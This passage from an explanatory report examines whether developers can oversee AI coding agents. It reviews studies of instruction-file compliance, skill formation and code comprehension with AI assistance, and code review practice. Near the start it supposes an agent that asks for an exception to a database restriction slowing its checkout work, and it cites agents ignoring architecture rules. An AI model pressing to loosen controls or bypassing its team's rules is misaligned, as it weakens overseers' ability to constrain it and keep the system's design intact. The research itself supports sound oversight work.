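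In 26 of the 33 cases, all the code that broke the rules was older than the project's first instruction file. Ghimire and Damian suggest that such rules often describe the architecture a team wants rather than the one it has. A new colleague who noticed the contradiction would ask about it, but an agent may have to guess. If an old program at the bank still charges fees by writing balances directly, the file should name it as an exception the team plans to remove.

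An agent that guesses may well rely on its instruction file. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex followed an outdated instruction file in about 90% of their choices. After the researchers added one sentence to the instructions, the agents followed the code in 91.4% of choices, up from 4.2%.

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,053 instructions from real projects against the changes that coding agents later made. Agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions and never followed 37.3%. Average compliance was 38.2% for the 40 instructions about architecture, compared with 59.8% overall. But architecture did not differ significantly from any other category after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

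These figures are rough because Voria and colleagues used AI-written scripts to check compliance, and only 71% of the 94 scripts they inspected tested the instruction correctly. Half of the instructions also had three or fewer relevant changes to check. Gloaguen (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, was more favourable, finding that agents followed instructions well on benchmark tasks. But the files didn't usually help them complete more tasks, and general overviews of the project were no use. Yu and colleagues also tried giving agents the design constraints that applied to each issue. The rate of violations fell by at most 6.35 percentage points and stayed above 30%.

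A team can enforce some rules without relying on the agent to follow them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites a tool called ContextCov, which turns written instructions into automatic checks. Compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% when the agent only received the rules as text. The bank could go further and set up its database so that only the ledger code can change balances. The agent's checkout function would then have failed its first test, even if neither the agent nor the reviewer knew what the ledger was for. But the agent might report that the restriction is slowing down checkout and ask for an exception, and someone would have to know enough about the ledger to refuse.

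## What experiments show when AI writes the code

Developers used to learn much of what they knew about a system or a library by writing code. Overseers who let an agent write the code have to learn it another way, such as by reading the code or asking questions about it. Since late 2025, several research groups have compared what people know after programming with and without AI. Their experiments measure either the skills people develop or how well they understand particular code.

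### Learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether programmers who use AI still learn the tools they work with. They recruited 52 people who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programs. More than half had been programming for at least seven years.

Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. The first was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and the second was to look up records and handle missing ones. All participants had written instructions and could search the web. Half, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that had access to their code and could write a complete, correct solution to either task.

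Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI, which tested concepts, code reading and debugging, but not code writing. The group that had worked without AI scored 4.15 points higher out of 27, or 15% of the maximum (the paper's figure is 17%). Cohen's d, the gap divided by the typical spread of scores, was 0.738. If the assistant made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur in about 1 in 100 such experiments (p = 0.010).

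The AI assistant didn't save a statistically significant amount of time. Everyone who had it finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time. But some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for it. The four AI users who only asked for code and pasted it in averaged 19.5 minutes, compared with about 23 for the group without AI.

Shen and Tamkin think participants learned from their errors. Those working without AI ran into a median of three errors, compared with one for those using AI. Some of these errors concerned the library's central ideas. For example, Python printed a warning when someone left out `await`, the mistake that would let every user pass the bank's permission check. A programmer who gets this warning has to find out what `await` does before going on.

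Learning from errors would explain why the gap was largest on the debugging questions. The gap was smallest on the code-reading questions, perhaps because both groups had read code during the tasks. The researchers hadn't planned the comparison by question type in advance, and they didn't directly test whether the errors caused the learning.

In an earlier pilot with 20 people, weak syntax recall seemed to slow those working without AI. All 20 used Python at least weekly, but several people without AI struggled with ordinary notation, such as the `try` and `except` lines that handle errors. In the group without AI, 60% finished both tasks in time, compared with 90% of the AI group, which was also significantly faster.

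For the main experiment, Shen and Tamkin gave everyone hints about this notation. The significant time saving disappeared, but the gap in knowledge of Trio remained. This fits the view that AI can replace syntax recall more easily than it can replace learning the concepts. The support is weak, though, because the pilot was so small that its large time saving may be partly due to chance.

### Six ways of using the assistant

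Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted 24 of the people with AI into six patterns of use:

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Hybrid code and explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
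| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Delegation | Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Progressive reliance | Began with questions, ended by handing over all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Iterative debugging | Repeatedly had AI check or fix the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

These groups are tiny, so one person could change an average a lot. People also chose their own approach, and someone who wants to know how a library works may learn more than others with or without an assistant. The scores therefore suggest which habits are worth testing, but they don't prove that adopting one would raise a person's score.

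People in both the delegation group and the generation-then-comprehension group had the assistant write their code. The two who then asked questions about the code scored 86%, while the four who didn't scored 39%. If a larger study found the same, developers could learn a good deal from code they hadn't written, as long as they asked questions about it.

People who retyped the assistant's code scored about the same as those who pasted it. Boykis's practice of writing a first version herself may still help, but the benefit would have to come from working out what to write.

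People who had the assistant find and fix their errors scored lowest. A coding agent now finds and fixes errors by itself, so its user may never see them. Shen and Tamkin tested only a chat assistant, but they expect agents to reduce learning further because agents require even less participation from the user.

### Understanding code that an agent has just written

Knowing a library helps with many programs, but an overseer also has to understand the specific code an agent adds. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested this understanding in 54 computer science students, who built a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe in which players place two symbols per turn on a five-by-five board.

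Half the students used an agent based on GPT-4.1, which edited their files and summarised its changes. The other half used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write the program themselves or adapt the snippets. The researchers gave this group a restricted chatbot instead of banning AI partly because people often break such bans. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

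The students had up to 50 minutes for the game. They then answered 12 questions about their own code, which they could no longer see apart from the snippets in the questions. A language model had tailored the questions to each student's program, and the researchers checked a sample. The average scores differed a lot by type of question:

| Question | With the agent | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
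| Which of these names are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

The largest gap is the least informative about a person's ability to oversee code, because it comes from a test of memory for exact wording, which a reviewer can see at any time by opening the file. The two snippets in each pair did the same thing, so students had to remember the wording to pick the right one. Students who had used the agent did only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

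The gap on the questions about purpose is more serious, because a reviewer who doesn't know what a function is for can hardly judge whether a change to it makes sense. The students could see the snippet, yet those who had used the agent got 37% of these questions wrong, compared with 14% for the others. In one question, they had to recognise that a function updates the displayed board to match the current state of the game.

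There was no such deficit on the remaining type of question, which asked about the effect of a change. In one example, a page element named `status` displays whose turn it is, and the program finds the element by that name. Students had to predict what would happen if someone renamed the element but left the program unchanged (the display would stop updating). This result is encouraging because predicting the effect of a change is close to what a code reviewer does.

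Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how the website behaves. The first explanation is doubtful because students with the chatbot scored lower on these questions than on any other type. However, each student answered only about three of them, all based on the same templates, so a similar result with different code would be more convincing.

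The students judged their own understanding fairly accurately, as those who felt they understood their code less well tended to score lower. But in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment on AI-written postconditions, people were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. A general sense of not knowing a program may therefore be a useful warning, even when confidence about a particular line is unreliable.

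In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues had 69 people, 14 of them professional developers, do one programming task with any AI tools they liked and another without AI, with up to 75 minutes for each. With AI, the median participant completed more than twice as much of the task. Right after each task, participants answered questions that a language model had generated about their code. The median share of correct answers was 87.5% with AI and 100% without.

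At least half the participants answered every question correctly after working without AI, so harder questions might have revealed a larger gap between them and the people who used AI. But people who worked without AI typically finished less of the task and may have had less code to remember. Balepur and colleagues checked for a similar problem and found that a student's success on the first task barely predicted comprehension.

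### Changing the code without the agent

Balepur and colleagues also gave their students a practical test. The students had 20 minutes to extend their game with a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. This time, both groups had only the chatbot.

Students who had built the game with the agent did about as well on this task as the others, scoring about 4 percentage points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. They started from better code but understood it less. In the researchers' statistical model, the better code raised their score by about 18 points, and the weaker comprehension lowered it by about 20.

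These estimates assume that weaker comprehension caused the lower scores. The experiment can't establish this because the researchers did not control how well students understood the code. Students who had used the agent did not do measurably worse on one small extension, and they had finished the original task faster and more accurately. The experiment can't show what would happen after many changes to the same program.

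Before building the game, the students took a 12-question quiz on web programming. Among students who used the chatbot, those with higher quiz scores built better games. Nearly all the students who used the agent built a good game, whatever their score. But in both groups, students with more prior knowledge understood their code better.

A teacher or employer who looks only at the finished program may therefore no longer be able to tell who knows how to program, although that knowledge still helps people understand the code. The quiz covered syntax recall, concepts, tracing and code writing, but the researchers analysed only the total score, so the result doesn't show which part of that knowledge helps or whether a developer can safely forget syntax.

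The students' scores also varied with how they used the agent. Those who rewrote the requirements in technical terms averaged 74% on the comprehension questions, compared with 65% for those who copied the requirements into the prompt, although the two groups had similar prior knowledge. Students who accepted the agent's changes file by file averaged 78%. Those who instead sent the next prompt, which accepted the previous changes automatically, averaged 62%, but they also had less prior knowledge.

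Even the students who went through the changes file by file scored below the average of those who used the chatbot. Some students saw little reason to read the code when they could check the game in a preview. One rarely reviewed the code despite expecting the habit to be "detrimental in the long run".

### Finding defects in code you wrote or prompted

Questions about a program test oversight only indirectly, because an overseer's job includes finding mistakes. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* describes an experiment in which 35 students, academics and professional developers searched code for seeded defects, which are errors a researcher adds on purpose.

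Each person had three small Java tasks: removing the line break at the end of a text, calculating grades, and calculating invoices. They wrote the code for one task themselves, used a chatbot for another, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task went with which condition. They didn't mention the later search for defects, so that nobody would study the code unusually closely.

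Once a participant's code had passed a set of tests, the experimenter put four defects into each of the two programs. The unseen program for the third task contained five. The experimenter might change a plus to a minus, reverse a condition or make a number too large by one. None of the defects was a syntax error, because the researchers wanted to test knowledge of the program's logic, not of the language. Participants therefore needed to read Java to do well, but not to remember how to write it.

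| | Self-written | AI-assisted | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Modelled time per defect | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Finds that people attributed to memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |
| Average time spent programming | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |

The modelled times account for differences between participants, tasks and task order. People were clearly better at checking AI-assisted code than unseen code, so they had learned something from prompting the chatbot and fitting its answers together. The difference between self-written and AI-assisted code was smaller and only just statistically significant (p = 0.043).

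### How much of the difference is memory

After the search, the experimenter asked participants whether they had found each marked defect by remembering the original code or had to think. Participants attributed 59.3% of their finds in self-written code to memory, which is roughly half of all the defects in that code. In AI-assisted code, they found about a quarter of all the defects from memory. This difference of about 25 percentage points is much larger than the overall difference of 8.5 points in defects found, so better memory for the original text could explain the whole advantage of self-written code.

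Understanding may still have played a part. People may remember a line because they once worked out why it had to be that way. When they recognise a changed line at once, nobody can tell whether they would also have found the error by reasoning.

But memory of this kind has limited use in code review. The participants had seen a correct version of their program before the experimenter changed it. Someone who had written `balance[src] < amount` in the transfer function might notice at once that the sign was reversed. When an agent submits new code, the reviewer has never seen a correct version. The original transfer function had no check for negative amounts, so the person who wrote it would not have noticed that one was missing.

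Memory is more useful when an agent changes code that a developer already knows. The developer may notice a missing condition or a calculation that now happens in a different order. An overseer who has never written or closely read the code lacks that advantage.

### Ten minutes saved and half a minute lost

Using the chatbot saved an average of 10 minutes and 10 seconds of programming time and added 30 seconds to the search for defects. Considering time alone, the developer would have to search the code for defects about 20 times to use up the time saved.

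The participants also missed more defects in the AI-assisted code, about one more for every three programs, with four defects in each program. That may not matter in a hobby project, but a missed defect in a bank's transfer function could easily take more than ten minutes to deal with.

People didn't obviously use the time they saved to check their work. In screen recordings, 27 of the 35 ran the tests when they had the chatbot, and 25 when they didn't. The other checks were also about equally common. Ten people said they had checked the AI's code only superficially. One described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done" and called it a problem for "my future self".

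The experiment may underestimate the difference for someone who uses an agent. Its participants used a chatbot based on Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model, and had to supply it with context and put its code in the right place. Those who took more of their code from the chatbot, or copied more of the task description into their prompts, later needed more time per defect. That analysis was exploratory, but its result is consistent with the patterns in the other experiments. A person who gives an agent one sentence and approves the result may know the code little better than the participants knew the unseen program.

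### Two experiments that found little difference

The experiments so far tested people on a library they were learning or on code they had just produced. Two smaller studies tested people on a larger existing application and found no significant difference in overall comprehension.

Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, had 15 graduate students add two similar features to a 3,818-line sports website. The students had 30 minutes to add one without AI, then 30 minutes to add the other with GitHub Copilot. With Copilot, they finished the first part of the work in about half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, compared with 4.2 without it. They understood the website about equally well in both cases, scoring 7.27 out of 15 points with Copilot and 7.86 without (p = 0.59).

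This is weak evidence that Copilot did no harm. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a real deficit of a point or two. The students also always used Copilot second, when they already knew the website, which should have raised their scores. Fatigue may have lowered them. The study does show that students can get good results without good understanding. One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first solution but scored 5 out of 15 for comprehension.

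Qiao and colleagues also compared the eight students who understood the code best after using Copilot with the seven who understood it least. On average, the stronger group went back to look at the code 10.8 times after writing or inserting some of it, and the weaker group did so 2.3 times. The weaker group spent 24% of the session reading Copilot's responses, three times the share in the stronger group. More skilled students may check more often anyway, so we can't tell whether checking improved their understanding.

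Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, studied 21 students who worked on an online shop with about 250 files. In the first task, which was to let customers register, eleven students could use ChatGPT and ten could use only the web. Everyone then added a login feature without AI or web access, to show how much they had learned from the first task. After each task, they drew the relevant parts of the system and answered questions about it.

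Average comprehension scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.59 with AI and 0.62 without it. Six of the 11 students with AI and four of the 10 without it completed the first task. Only three students completed the second task, one from the AI group and two from the other, which is too few to show whether AI affected what they had learned.

With groups this small, the study could also have missed a sizeable gap in comprehension. Given how widely the scores varied, it was likely to detect only a difference of about 0.3 or more. A gap as large as Shen and Tamkin's, relative to the spread of scores, would have been about 0.18. The two results are therefore compatible, even though only one is statistically significant.

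### Three kinds of reliance

Alakmeh and colleagues argue that such averages hide large differences between people. From the recordings, questionnaires and results, they divided the students into three groups:

| Group | Students | Comprehension score | Finished the second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficient: understand, plan and carry out a change alone | 3 | 0.73 | 3 |
| Understanding-gated: understand and plan, but rely on AI to carry out the change | 10 | 0.76 | 0 |
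| AI-steered: rely on AI to plan and carry out the change | 8 | 0.36 | 0 |

Four of the five AI-steered students who could use ChatGPT finished the first task, mostly by pasting in its code. None of the three who had to work without it finished.

The researchers used the students' comprehension results when they formed the groups, so some of the difference between 0.76 and 0.36 was built in. The groups also include students who had no AI during the experiment, and some of the AI-steered students may have relied on AI because they already found the system hard to understand. The difference therefore doesn't show that relying on AI lowered their comprehension by that amount.

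The understanding-gated group is the most relevant to developers who oversee agents. These students understood the system as well as the self-sufficient ones, but most couldn't turn their plans into working code and got stuck on details such as the database library. So people can understand a system well without being fluent enough to change it by hand. ChatGPT didn't solve this problem for many of the students, who lost time trying to debug its suggestions, but the lack of fluency might matter much less with a current agent.

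### From an afternoon to a career

Each of these experiments tested people within minutes or hours of the work. The chat assistants in two of them used GPT-4o, and Balepur and colleagues' agent used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. Current agents finish far more tasks without help, so their users run into fewer errors and have less reason to look at the code. Their code may also be closer to what a developer expects, which could make it easier to understand. We therefore can't determine from these results whether the gap would be larger or smaller with current agents.

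None of the six experiments measured skill retention. Many of Shen and Tamkin's participants were experienced, and people with seven or more years of experience also scored lower on average when they had AI. But because they were learning an unfamiliar library, their scores show that AI can keep an experienced programmer from gaining a new skill, not whether it weakens skills they already have.

We also don't know how the gap in comprehension changes over time. Developers may forget most of the lines in a function within six months of writing it. If they find defects in their own code mainly because they remember its text, they would lose much of their advantage by then. If writing the code taught them why it works, the advantage could last. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by seeding defects in the same programs six months later and again asking people how they found them.

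## What code review demands of the reviewer

Participants in these experiments answered questions about programs they had just built, but a code reviewer has to judge a change that an agent or another person wrote, often with more changes waiting. How much the reviewer needs to understand depends on the purpose of the review.

### What review is for

Teams once inspected code in formal meetings, with a moderator and other assigned roles. A lighter kind of review has replaced those meetings. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) lists its goals as finding defects, improving the code, spreading knowledge, keeping the team aware of changes and sharing ownership of the code. A reviewer at the bank who asks why the new checkout skips the ledger may prevent a defect, protect the design and teach the author something. Review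 also takes a lot of time. Developers at Google spend about an hour on average guiding a change from submission to integration, according to *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026).

In a 2013 study at Microsoft by Bacchelli and Bird, developers and managers gave finding defects as the main reason for code review, but the reviews dealt with defects less than people expected. The main difficulty was understanding the change. A reviewer who doesn't understand a change can comment on little beyond names and layout.

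The 2026 study, which Bird also worked on, examines how AI has changed code review. The researchers interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them with heavy review loads, and then surveyed 2,590 others in July and August. Of the 322 people who answered questions about how their reviewing had changed, 71% said they now focused more on higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. More than half said they spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem. Newman and colleagues found that reviewers still had the old difficulties, including understanding a change and the reason for it.

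### Reviewing a change to the transfer function

Suppose someone at the bank asks an agent to "charge customers 2 cents for each transfer to someone else". The agent opens a pull request that adds three lines to the end of the transfer function:

```python
def transfer(src, dst, amount, request_id):
    if amount <= 0:
        raise ValueError("amount must be positive")
    with database.transaction(isolation="serializable"):
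        if request_id in done:
            return
        if balance[src] < amount:
            raise ValueError("insufficient funds")
        balance[src] -= amount
        balance[dst] += amount
        ledger.append((src, dst, amount))
        done.add(request_id)
    if owner[src] is not owner[dst]:    # new
        balance[src] -= FEE             # new
        balance[BANK] += FEE            # new
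```

`owner` holds the customer number of each account's owner, `FEE` is 2, and `BANK` is the bank's own account. The agent's test, which passes, sends 100 cents from an account that holds 500 to another customer's account and checks that 398 remain.

*How To Review Code* recommends looking at the overall design on a first pass and the details on a later one, so the reviewer might begin with what the person asked for. The request doesn't cover a customer who has exactly 100 cents and wants to send all of it, which leaves nothing for the fee. The bank could refuse the transfer or waive the fee, and the reviewer has to find out which it wants.

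Next, the reviewer checks what must stay true. The total of all balances stays the same, because the fee leaves one account and arrives in another. A repeated request can't incur a second fee, because `return` ends the whole function. But the check for sufficient funds still compares the balance with the transfer amount alone. The customer with 100 cents can send all 100, and the fee then takes her balance to −2.

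The new lines are also vulnerable if the function stops halfway, because their indentation puts them outside the transaction. If the server crashes after the transaction and before the fee, the retry finds the identifier in `done` and ends, so the bank never collects its 2 cents. If it crashes between the last two lines, the customer loses 2 cents that are never credited to anyone.

The change also violates the design. Like the faster checkout, it alters balances without adding a ledger entry, so the bank can't explain the missing 2 cents to a customer.

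The first new line has another mistake. It compares the customer numbers with `is not`, which is as unreliable for large numbers as `is`. A customer who moves money between her own accounts may therefore pay the fee. The agent's test can't reveal this because its two accounts belong to different people. The line should use `!=`.

| Question | What the reviewer finds | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|
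| What did the person ask for? | A missing rule for customers who send everything they have | The bank's requirements |
| What must stay true? | A balance of −2 | Invariants |
| What if it stops halfway? | A fee that never arrives, or 2 cents that vanish | Failure modes |
| Does it respect the design? | Fees with no ledger entry | Architectural intent |
| What does each new line do? | A fee on some transfers between a customer's own accounts | Recognition and semantics of Python |

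None of these questions requires the reviewer to recall syntax. The reviewer would need to do so only to write the fix by hand, and could instead ask the agent in plain English to put the fee inside the transaction, check the balance against the amount plus the fee, add a ledger entry and compare the customer numbers by value.

Reading knowledge matters for more than the last row, though. Someone who doesn't know what the indentation means would think the transaction protects the fee, and so would get the question about crashes wrong despite understanding crashes. A capable agent would probably avoid most of these mistakes, but the reviewer has to ask the same questions to find out whether it has.

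### Whether reviewing depends on writing

Many developers believe that people who stop writing code lose the ability to judge it. Ekrem (2026), in *If you stop writing code, you also get worse at reviewing it*, argues this by analogy, without data. In Ekrem's examples, a great jazz guitarist who stopped playing and only told others what to play would not stay great, and an author who only gave feedback on other people's prose, most of it written by AI, would write worse and worse.

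Both comparisons are about the ability to produce something, while the essay's title is about the ability to judge it. The guitarist would surely play worse after five years, but it is much less obvious that he would stop hearing wrong notes. The conclusion about review follows only if writing code builds the ability to spot errors, that ability fades when a person stops writing code, and reading code doesn't maintain it.

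Botmonster Tech's *Stop writing code and you get worse at reviewing AI code* (2026), a blog post about Ekrem's essay, argues that developers notice a loop that runs once too often because they have written such a loop themselves. Shen and Tamkin's experiment fits this, since the people who worked without AI ran into more errors and did better on debugging questions. People also find more seeded defects in code they wrote, though this may be because they remember it. The post's other example is a developer who distrusts code that retries failed calls because such code once took down a service, but anyone who dealt with the outage could learn that lesson without having written the code. Writing code is probably one good way, among others, to learn to spot errors.

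The evidence that developers get worse at spotting errors when they stop writing code is anecdotal, and several of the anecdotes describe a different loss. Botmonster Tech reports two from Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. One commenter became a team lead, stopped understanding the code base, and began to focus on trivia in reviews. Their reviews became useful again only after they had written code in it. They seem to have lost their understanding of one system, which may be weak evidence about their general ability to spot errors. Another developer, with 30 years' experience, had spent a year building large systems with AI before a live coding interview. They could easily discuss the algorithm and its efficiency, but struggled with every line of syntax. Their recall of syntax had faded while their reasoning stayed intact, which if anything counts against the argument.

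*You Used to Know Good Code* describes leaders who had been away from code for so long that they couldn't distinguish a sound pattern from a generated one. This is one writer's opinion of colleagues, however, and we don't know how well the leaders could tell the difference before.

In *Why write code in 2026*, Turnbull (2026) says that reading code isn't enough to keep him catching problems. AI generates most of his code, but he still writes some by hand because he feels less ownership of code that he only reads and approves, and he misses poor code. He describes this mainly as a lapse of attention. A reviewer whose mind wanders may miss an error that they would recognise at once if someone pointed to it, which is a problem but not a loss of skill.

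Reviewing also seems to be partly a skill of its own. In *Read Less, Steer More*, ezyang (2026) describes coaching junior developers who found that working with agents required much more code reading than they were used to. ezyang writes that going from mostly writing code to mostly reviewing it was hard even before AI. If writing code were enough to make someone a good reviewer, that move should have been easy. Consistent with this, Baum and colleagues found that people who regularly practised review caught somewhat more defects.

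Team leads and architects who rarely write code are the obvious counterexample to the claim that reviewing well requires writing code. McCreary (2026), in *I don't write code anymore*, describes moving into a similar role after 25 years of programming. In early 2026 he wrote the tests and let AI write more of the code. By spring AI was writing both, and he reviewed the results much as a team lead would. By October AI was reviewing the pull requests too, and he barely looked at the code. He doesn't report losing his judgment, but he reviewed without writing for only a few months and has since stopped reviewing. Karpathy also thinks he can review well without writing, but he had only recently stopped writing code when he said so.

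So the argument is plausible but largely untested. A good test would need code that is new to all the reviewers. Otherwise, those who still write code would have an advantage simply because they knew the system.

### How carefully people read AI-written code

Ekrem suspects that many developers no longer read half of what they approve. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, most of them software engineers, for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*. A quarter said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it. Another 45% read the code but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% skimmed it or ran it straight away.

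All but one of the 116 respondents had at some time accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, though most developers could probably say the same about code from colleagues. The more informative result is that respondents who said they read code more carefully reported such bugs less often (a correlation of −0.53). Both measures were self-reported, however, so the correlation could arise because people who think of themselves as careful remember fewer mistakes.

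About 11% of respondents with up to seven years of programming experience read every line, compared with about half of the 41 respondents who had more. Perhaps long experience teaches people to distrust code that looks right, or perhaps senior developers have more freedom to take their time.

Latif and colleagues also watched 14 developers at work and asked them to explain or change part of what they had just built with AI. Developers understood the code if they had written it themselves or if it followed conventions their team shared. Seniority didn't predict who understood it. The finding about conventions is encouraging for reviewers, because a team can make code it hasn't written easier to understand by having agents follow them.

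A developer can verify code without reading much of it. Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 137 software professionals, also in Bangladesh, for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*. While 89.8% said they regularly verified AI-written code, 47.4% had seen the quality of code review fall. In Latif and colleagues' survey, the most common check was to run the program and look at the output, which would not reveal a problem with the transfer fee on an ordinary day. Both surveys relied on volunteers, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

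The much larger survey by Newman and colleagues found similar worries. About 35% of respondents said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. Among those who could compare, 47% said this happened more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 19% said it happened less often. Respondents were also more likely to say that subtly incorrect code had become more common (40%) than rarer (26%). One interviewee described a change that fixed the intended problem but would have broken mail viewing for almost everyone. The team noticed this only after accepting the change.

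Some things had improved. Respondents were more likely to say that pull request descriptions now lacked context less often (47%) than more often (20%).

A reviewer who doesn't understand a change can ask its author, but this has become less reliable. Almost half the respondents said authors were more often unable to explain or justify a change than before, and about a quarter said this happened less often. One interviewee regularly asks authors why they did something and is told that the AI did it and they left it that way. The reviewer may then be the first person to try to understand the code.

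### Whether agents are to blame for weaker reviews

Developers may misjudge their own reviewing, so records are a useful check. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 projects and found that their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after they adopted agents. This looks like automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works.

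However, the study also covered 228 developers in projects with no agent activity and compared the two groups using difference-in-differences. This method subtracts the change in the group without agents from the change in the group that adopted them over the same period, and attributes the remainder to agents. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without agents.

Reviews in the projects without agents had changed in much the same way, so Awan attributes the decline to wider trends in software development. Agents were associated with one large change, a 76.8% increase in the length of pull request descriptions, and with small improvements in testing. The longer descriptions may not mean developers took more care, since agents can write them too.

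The comparison is a good reason not to blame agents for every hasty approval, but AI could still be part of the wider trend, because developers in the comparison group may have used chat assistants or agents that left no trace in the project. The speed and detail of a review also don't measure how many defects the reviewer missed.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used the same kind of method on records from 718 companies and found nearly the opposite. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision.

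Both results may be right. Awan tracked individual developers, while Chen and Stratton tracked whole companies, where paid colleagues may be less free to approve a change without checking it closely. A review can also take longer because it waits in a queue. More comments may mean that reviewers became more careful, or only that they received worse code. Neither study supports the claim that working with agents makes people careless reviewers.

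### What AI review assistants change

Many reviewers now also have an AI system read the change. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 82% had used AI for review, and 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on a pull request. They most often used AI to understand the change (79%). Many also had it draft comments, which 46% posted selectively, while another 23% let it post comments automatically and unedited.

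Most respondents thought AI had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%). Yet people who used it were slightly more likely to struggle with the number of reviews, probably because people with long queues have more reason to turn to AI.

An assistant would have a good chance of catching several mistakes in the transfer fee, including `is not`, the negative balance and the position of the new lines, because they are all visible in the function. It would be less likely to flag the missing ledger entry unless someone had documented the rule, and it couldn't determine how the bank wants to treat a customer who sends everything she has. More than half of Newman and colleagues' respondents said AI comments failed to cover all the important issues at least half the time, and 32% said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project at least that often.

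This division of labour supports the idea that reviewers can give up some low-level checking and concentrate on intent and design. But they still have to judge the assistant's comments. One interviewee had seen AI comments that sounded reasonable but made no sense, and had seen authors introduce new problems by following them. A reviewer needs much the same knowledge to reject such a comment as to write a correct one.

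Reviewers may also stop checking the code themselves. About 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after they had relied on AI. The interviewees offered strategies for most of the difficulties with AI review, such as giving the AI project documents or running several AI reviewers at once, but none for overreliance.

Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, no longer thinks a person has to read every line. Laycock (2026), in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, suggests teams have been using review to solve the wrong problems. But Osmani still wants a person to own the decision to ship each change, and that person needs some basis for that decision.

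### Too little skill or too little time

Two people at the bank might both approve the pull request for the transfer fee. One helped design the ledger but has 40 other pull requests waiting, and spends two minutes on this one. The other spends an hour on it but has never learned what the ledger is for. Both write "looks good to me", and nobody can tell from the record which of them lacked time and which lacked knowledge. Giving each of them another hour would reveal the difference, because the first would probably notice the missing ledger entry and the second would not.

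Much of the recent evidence about shallow review concerns time. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, reports that over a year at Meta, the number of changes per developer rose by 51% and the lines of code per human-submitted change rose by 106%. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer produced about three times as much code. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. One of Jahan and colleagues' interviewees generated about 65,000 lines in five days, more than even a highly skilled reviewer could check carefully in two weeks. After reviewing for that long, the interviewee still hadn't opened all the files.

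Reviewers also face pressure from other people. About 41% of Newman and colleagues' respondents felt pressure at least half the time to review faster. One interviewee said of code authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026), citing earlier research in *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?*, note that developers tend to avoid the effort of understanding code when their priority is finishing the task.

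But more time doesn't help with everything. In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, people who caught an incorrect postcondition had spent only a little longer on it than people who approved one. The team lead whose reviews had become trivial needed to relearn the code base, and a shorter review queue alone would not have been enough for that.

Reviewers who lack time therefore need different remedies from those who lack knowledge. In Newman and colleagues' survey, the most popular change to review practice outside the AI tools was to expect authors to review their own work before submitting it, which spares reviewers from finding mistakes the author could have caught. Limits on the size of a pull request also save time, and more paid hours for review provide it. None of these changes would help the second reviewer at the bank learn about the ledger, which takes good documentation, training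 or a colleague who explains it. Only 12% of respondents had used or seen training or knowledge-sharing sessions for review.

Lack of time can also leave reviewers knowing less about the code, because review is one way developers learn about the systems they maintain. One interviewee called it "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product". Another said that people no longer had time to read the code and learn from it during review. A developer who knows the ledger well today but skims every change for the next year may then miss a problem even with a whole afternoon to review one pull request.

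## How unused skills fade and what practice preserves

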